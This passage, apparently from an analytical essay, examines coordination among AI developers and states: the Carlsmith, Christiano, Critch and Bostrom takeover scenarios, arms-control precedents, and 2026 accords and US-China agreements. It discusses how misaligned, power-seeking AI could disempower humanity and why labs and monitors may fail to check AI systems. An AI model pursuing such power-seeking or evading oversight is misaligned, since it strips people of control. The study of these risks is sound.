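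The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A company that gives up a month or two of sales might not give up a year. Anthropic's pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training is encouraging in the same limited way. Cancelling a release may not prevent deployment in Carlsmith's sense, because he counts a system as deployed once it has real influence, even if only through people who follow its advice. A company could keep a model from the public and still let it guide important research.

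The companies' written policies are evidence on the other side. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

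Anthropic had included a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate all the companies.

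In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from a stricter set that it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

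Both companies described competitive pressure in their own policies, and their reasoning resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. If a rival has already created the danger, one company's caution may barely reduce it. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. If every developer promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that developer could lower everyone's standards by lowering its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met the condition.

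Such clauses show that a company has prepared to lower its safeguards, not that it has done so. They could help keep standards high if rivals believed that everyone would stay careful as long as the others did. But a promise is easier to keep when it has an exception for the situation in which keeping it would be hardest. The shelved model is better evidence than the clauses of what OpenAI will do when a test reveals a problem, while the clauses better indicate what it might do if a less careful rival were winning.

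This restraint would probably lower Carlsmith's total only modestly. Suppose that half of the risk in premise 4 came from developers who knew about a problem and deployed anyway, and that restraint prevented half of those cases. The probability of premise 4 would fall from 65 percent to about 49, and the total from 5.1 percent to about 3.9. The remaining risk would come from developers who ignored the warnings and from systems whose faults nobody had found. A company can reduce the second risk with better tests, but it cannot make its rivals run them.

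## What each account assumes about coordination

A company that cannot make its rivals run better tests can still try to negotiate an agreement under which they all do. The six texts differ widely on how likely such agreements are. They rarely give reasons, because most of them describe what happens when rivals have no agreement or a bad one.

### The accounts side by side

The last column of the table names the simple game that each account most resembles. An actor that was sure its rival would hold back would also hold back in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The accounts seldom describe what the actors want in enough detail to show which game applies, so these entries are interpretations.

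| Account | Who must agree | What blocks agreement | Do they see the danger in time? | Would agreement be enough? | Closest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Mainly states, since companies have regulators above them | No common authority, weak monitoring and penalties | Possibly, if they start while relations are calm | Often, but not certainly | Assurance game |
| Bostrom, Type-2a | A few powerful states | Fear of a first strike, or profit from one | Yes | Yes, if a global body enforces it | Assurance game, unless attacking pays |
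| Bostrom, Type-2b | Most of the world's states | Each gains by leaving the sacrifice to others | Often, but they act slowly | Yes, if states enforce it | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Christiano, 2019 | Rival states | Fear of decline, and experts who disagree | Many people sense it, but the evidence stays unclear | For Part I, probably; for Part II, only if the extra time leads to better alignment | Prisoner's dilemma while the danger is in doubt |
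| Christiano, 2021 | The United States and China | Whichever stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant | Yes at first, but later they cannot tell | Only if they stop while people can still check the machines | Assurance game in the early stages |
| Critch | Competing companies and the states that regulate them | Bargaining is slow and costly, and each gains by automating | Usually too late | Yes, if it covers nearly all of them | Prisoner's dilemma |
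| Carlsmith | Every developer able to deploy a dangerous system | Rivalry, costs that fall on others, and different views of the risk | Sometimes, but some faults stay hidden | It would help, but not with faults nobody has found | Depends on who bears the damage |

The accounts differ most on when people recognize the danger. The leaders in Bostrom's first-strike example know that a nuclear war would ruin them and lack only a way to trust each other. The public in Critch's production web gets cheap goods and free houses until it depends on the companies that provide them. Negotiators in the first case can start with the terms of a deal, but in the second they must first persuade people that they need one.

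Christiano's two accounts also differ in what prevents coordination. The 2019 account considers only states that slow down on their own, so the obstacle is a lack of agreement. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, governments do sign treaties, and the obstacle is a lack of monitoring. Scholars study the treaties as they might study a biological system they have little hope of understanding. More diplomacy might solve the lack of agreement, but the monitoring problem would remain even between two governments that trusted each other completely, because neither could check its own machines.

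Bostrom builds weak governance into his definition of the world's default condition. His conclusion that safety requires much stronger governance therefore follows partly from that definition, although he doesn't claim that the world can never leave that condition. Critch thinks the obstacle to coordination is partly technical. He told Christiano that humanity was on course for a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that all parties dislike and could have avoided by reaching an agreement. He expected this to change only with significant progress in how organisations equipped with AI bargain with one another.

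Carlsmith takes the least definite position on coordination. His figure for premise 5 leaves a 60 percent chance that very damaging power-seeking by AI systems would stop short of disempowering humanity. Agreement between governments might stop it, but so might technical skill, luck or the limits of the systems themselves, so we cannot infer from the 60 percent how well he expects people to coordinate.

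### Two treaties as grounds for hope

Zwetsloot and Dafoe end their article by noting that nations have sometimes averted the unintended effects of a new technology, "at least for a while", citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. In their view, such cooperation becomes possible when leaders realize that they share a risk and would all gain by reducing it, even if they otherwise compete. They do not describe either treaty, and the details make both look like easier cases for cooperation than AI.

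Under the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build missile defences at no more than two sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974. A country with good defences has less to fear from retaliation, so limiting them made a first strike less attractive to both. Each side could check on the other with its own satellites, because missile defence needs enormous radars. In 1983 the Americans discovered one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. But either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

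The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few companies made most of them, and substitutes were being developed. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so refusing to join brought little advantage, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Violations also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling, and a year later researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China.

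Both treaties met the four conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list, though the ABM Treaty had only a weak way to punish a country for breaking or leaving it. AI is harder to monitor. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the computers are training or whether anyone has tested the result. A country could also gain far more by cheating on an AI agreement, whereas nobody expected refrigerants to determine which power would dominate the century. The treaties show that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but not that they would limit one they thought their future wealth and security depended on.

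### What makes companies more likely to cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied the same problem among companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, published in July 2019. They argued that competition could lead AI developers to invest too little in safety, and named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
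- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of others' cooperation.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The first condition concerns what a company expects its rival to do, and each of the others concerns one of the four payoffs in the two simple games. Suppose two companies are in the prisoner's dilemma and a new rule cuts only the payoff for rushing against a cautious rival, from 4 points to 2. Caution is then the better choice whenever the rival is more than 50 percent likely to be cautious, so the companies are now in an assurance game. If a shared fund also compensates a company that was cautious while its rival rushed, raising its payoff from 1 to 1.5, that threshold falls to about 33 percent. Several modest measures could therefore make caution much safer for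 companies without removing the rivalry.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested four strategies. Companies and policy-makers could correct mistaken beliefs that make cooperation look hopeless, work together on shared research problems, open more of AI development to outside oversight, and reward developers who meet high standards. These suggestions rest on theory and comparisons with other industries, since there was little cooperation between AI developers to study in 2019. The strategies suit companies better than states, because companies can ask a government to enforce their agreements.

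The fourth condition is hardest to meet in a close race. Dafoe later described competitive pressure as how much extra effort improves an actor's chance of winning. That improvement can be large between close rivals, as in the 2016 race model. Equal rivals therefore have the most to gain from an agreement but are also the most tempted to break it.

### Shulman and Critch on the great powers

Carl Shulman thought that governments would probably make an agreement if they understood what was at stake. Commenting on Critch's stories in 2021, he pointed out that few governments would have to be involved. He put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. That is about 40 percent of the world economy, and he said that AI and computing were even more concentrated. Such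 powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

Shulman assumes that AI systems serve their owners well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe. Extremely capable AI advisers would then tell leaders that a conflict, or a haven for unregulated AI, was likely to kill everybody, including the leaders themselves. They would also help a government stop any AI company or product that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of powers could force a slowdown, because they would be few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman added that this could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

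Critch asked whether this meant that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up human control, and if so, how confident Shulman was. Critch himself saw at least a 10 percent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity unintentionally went extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3 percent. He had lowered both estimates significantly over about three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss harmful outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

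Shulman replied, without giving a percentage, that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He thought it quite possible that a revolt by AI systems would involve software from several companies or countries. But he expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger, and he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people still developing the technology.

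His last point makes his argument less reassuring, because leaders would get honest advice of this quality only after developers had built and aligned very capable systems. The advisers therefore could not help much with the race to build those systems. The companies and governments in that race would have to rely on ordinary human advice to cooperate, and many of them would disagree about the danger.

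Shulman and Critch also imagined different kinds of danger. In Shulman's scenario, leaders hear that they are about to die. In Critch's story about a subculture that cares only for power, each change is too subtle to make leaders call a meeting. An adviser as capable as Shulman expects should be able to see where a slow change is heading, but leaders would still have to accept a loss now to prevent a harm that might be decades away, which governments have often been reluctant to do. Critch's percentages are odds at which he said he would bet, not calculated estimates, so they reflect how worried he was but give Shulman no new reason to agree.

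### Nuclear restraint or climate policy

Sammy Martin, who joined the discussion a few months later, had compared the same two precedents in a September 2021 post, *Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios*. In the optimistic case, governments handle AI like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, and in the pessimistic case they handle it like climate change, where they have done much less than would be best for the world.

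Martin thought it unrealistic that people would deploy transformative AI after a series of worsening accidents with dangerous systems. He compared this to an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a temporary advantage, until the two countries annihilated each other in the 1950s. Following the researcher Anders Sandberg, he also argued that the large number of nuclear near misses is a good sign, because it suggests that something pushes strongly against the worst outcome.

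Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning about near misses. If the Cold War had included 20 near misses, each with a 50 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about one in a million. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would have been about 36 percent. The absence of war is therefore evidence for the lower figure. But it doesn't show that the overall risk was small, since even the lower figure implies a 64 percent chance of nuclear war.

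AI resembles the nuclear case if the harm is sudden, obvious and likely to hit the people who decide, and the climate case if the harm builds up slowly and falls mostly on others. Martin's argument also depends on the accidents happening where people can see them, unlike the final failure in Christiano's 2021 story.

Another commenter on Critch's stories thought that a slower takeoff makes failures involving many actors less likely, because people have longer to coordinate, but that it reduces the danger from a single AI system much more. If progress were slow enough, failures among many actors would be the larger part of the remaining risk.

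Sam Clarke and Martin had already compared seven stories in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, including both halves of Christiano's 2019 essay, his 2021 story and two of Critch's. They found that three questions were enough to tell the seven apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what kind of misaligned goals the systems have. They treated the strength of competitive pressure as a separate question. Separating it from the number of systems is useful because many systems could also take over a world whose governments had stopped competing.

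### A survey of researchers

In 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety or governance researchers, most of them at leading organisations, to find out which of these scenarios specialists thought most likely. They received 75 replies and published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the survey's respondents divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three were takeovers by misaligned AI: the sudden takeover in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the two halves of Christiano's 2019 essay. The remaining two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave the three takeovers a combined probability of 50 percent. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of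 their own answers. Since entering the field, 69 percent of them had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario.

These answers confirm that by 2020 many specialists had moved away from the picture of a single system suddenly taking over. They are much weaker evidence about coordination, because the survey did not ask whether rivals could agree to stop. A respondent could expect Christiano's scenarios either because governments would fail to cooperate or because alignment would prove too hard even if they did. The respondents had also chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so their views may differ from those of other AI researchers.

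### What American companies agreed in 2026

AI companies have made several agreements or proposals since then, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, so it does not restrain Chinese developers.

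In an assurance game, the companies would need evidence of one another's caution, and outside auditors could give them better evidence. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are meant to check those controls. The audits will reassure rivals only if the standards are demanding and the companies let others see the results.

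Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), but it creates no legal duties. A company that broke it would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter regulation. The threat of regulation is somewhat credible because the White House is considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The accord contains no call to slow down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

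OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a joint slowdown. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If they mean it, and other laboratories feel the same way, the companies are in an assurance game. But the proposal binds nobody, and a company that ignored it would lose at most some goodwill.

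The proposal also needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a passage probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, their geometric mean is 1/8, so its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. A laboratory could calculate this with little compute, and an auditor could repeat the calculation on text the laboratory had never seen.

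Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Such a model could become much better at hacking, for example, without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. Companies under competitive pressure would therefore have reason to stay within the limit while making their models more capable in ways perplexity does not measure.

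Inspectors who could see only a laboratory's hardware might misjudge what it had built, even though data centres are hard to hide. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had recently accounted for most of the gains in ability. His reply supports the view that the difficulty of monitoring, as well as a lack of goodwill, is a serious obstacle to coordination. It is also encouraging that a direct competitor answered the proposal within a week with data and an offer of help.

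The same two companies have cooperated on narrower problems. In August 2025 they published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, a form of monitoring that few rival companies would accept. On 5 December 2026 they issued a joint statement about weaknesses their AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications and payments. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

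The cryptography statement commits only these two companies. It is a public promise rather than a contract, although a leak could do great harm and would badly damage the responsible company's reputation. Outsiders cannot easily check who has access to the findings, though the companies have told the US government about the weaknesses. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the statement announced no pause.

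This agreement was probably easy to reach. Neither company earns much by publishing ways to break encryption, and both would suffer if criminals used them. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, two companies acting alone can delay the spread of a dangerous discovery but cannot prevent it.

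### The United States and China in 2026

Governments have shown little interest in the strong global governance that Bostrom thought necessary. In February 2026 the American delegation to an AI summit in India spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry, whereas the first such declaration, signed in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety. Later the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed American-backed principles favouring light regulation and no new regulatory agencies, which suggests that rivals can agree about AI when the agreement requires little of them.

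The United States and China have gone somewhat further, setting up a regular dialogue in September on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

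The channel could still reduce the danger of a first strike. If an AI system caused a blackout or broke into a military network by mistake, a quick warning might convince the other government that it was not under attack. But a government planning an attack could send the same message, so the warning would work best if the other side could check it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither would face an obvious penalty for staying silent about an incident unless the other discovered it.

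On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He left the agreement's scope unclear, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A rule for major actions alone would not cover most uses of military AI. The promise builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

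The agreement concerns the two governments and their armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector could count drones but could not tell from the outside whether a person would approve each attack, and an army might be able to remove that step by changing its software. The main consequence of a breach would be that the other side stopped complying too, which deters a government only if it values the other's restraint more than the speed it would gain.

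Even if the two governments fully kept the promise Bessent described, human officers could still retaliate on a faulty report, as they do in one version of Critch's flash war. To prevent such a war, the governments would also have to give the officers time to doubt the report and a second source to check it against.

Competition continued that week. On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement may have been possible for that reason, since both leaders could promise to keep people in charge of their weapons without giving up any progress in AI.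 They have not yet accepted a limit that would weaken either country's competitive position.
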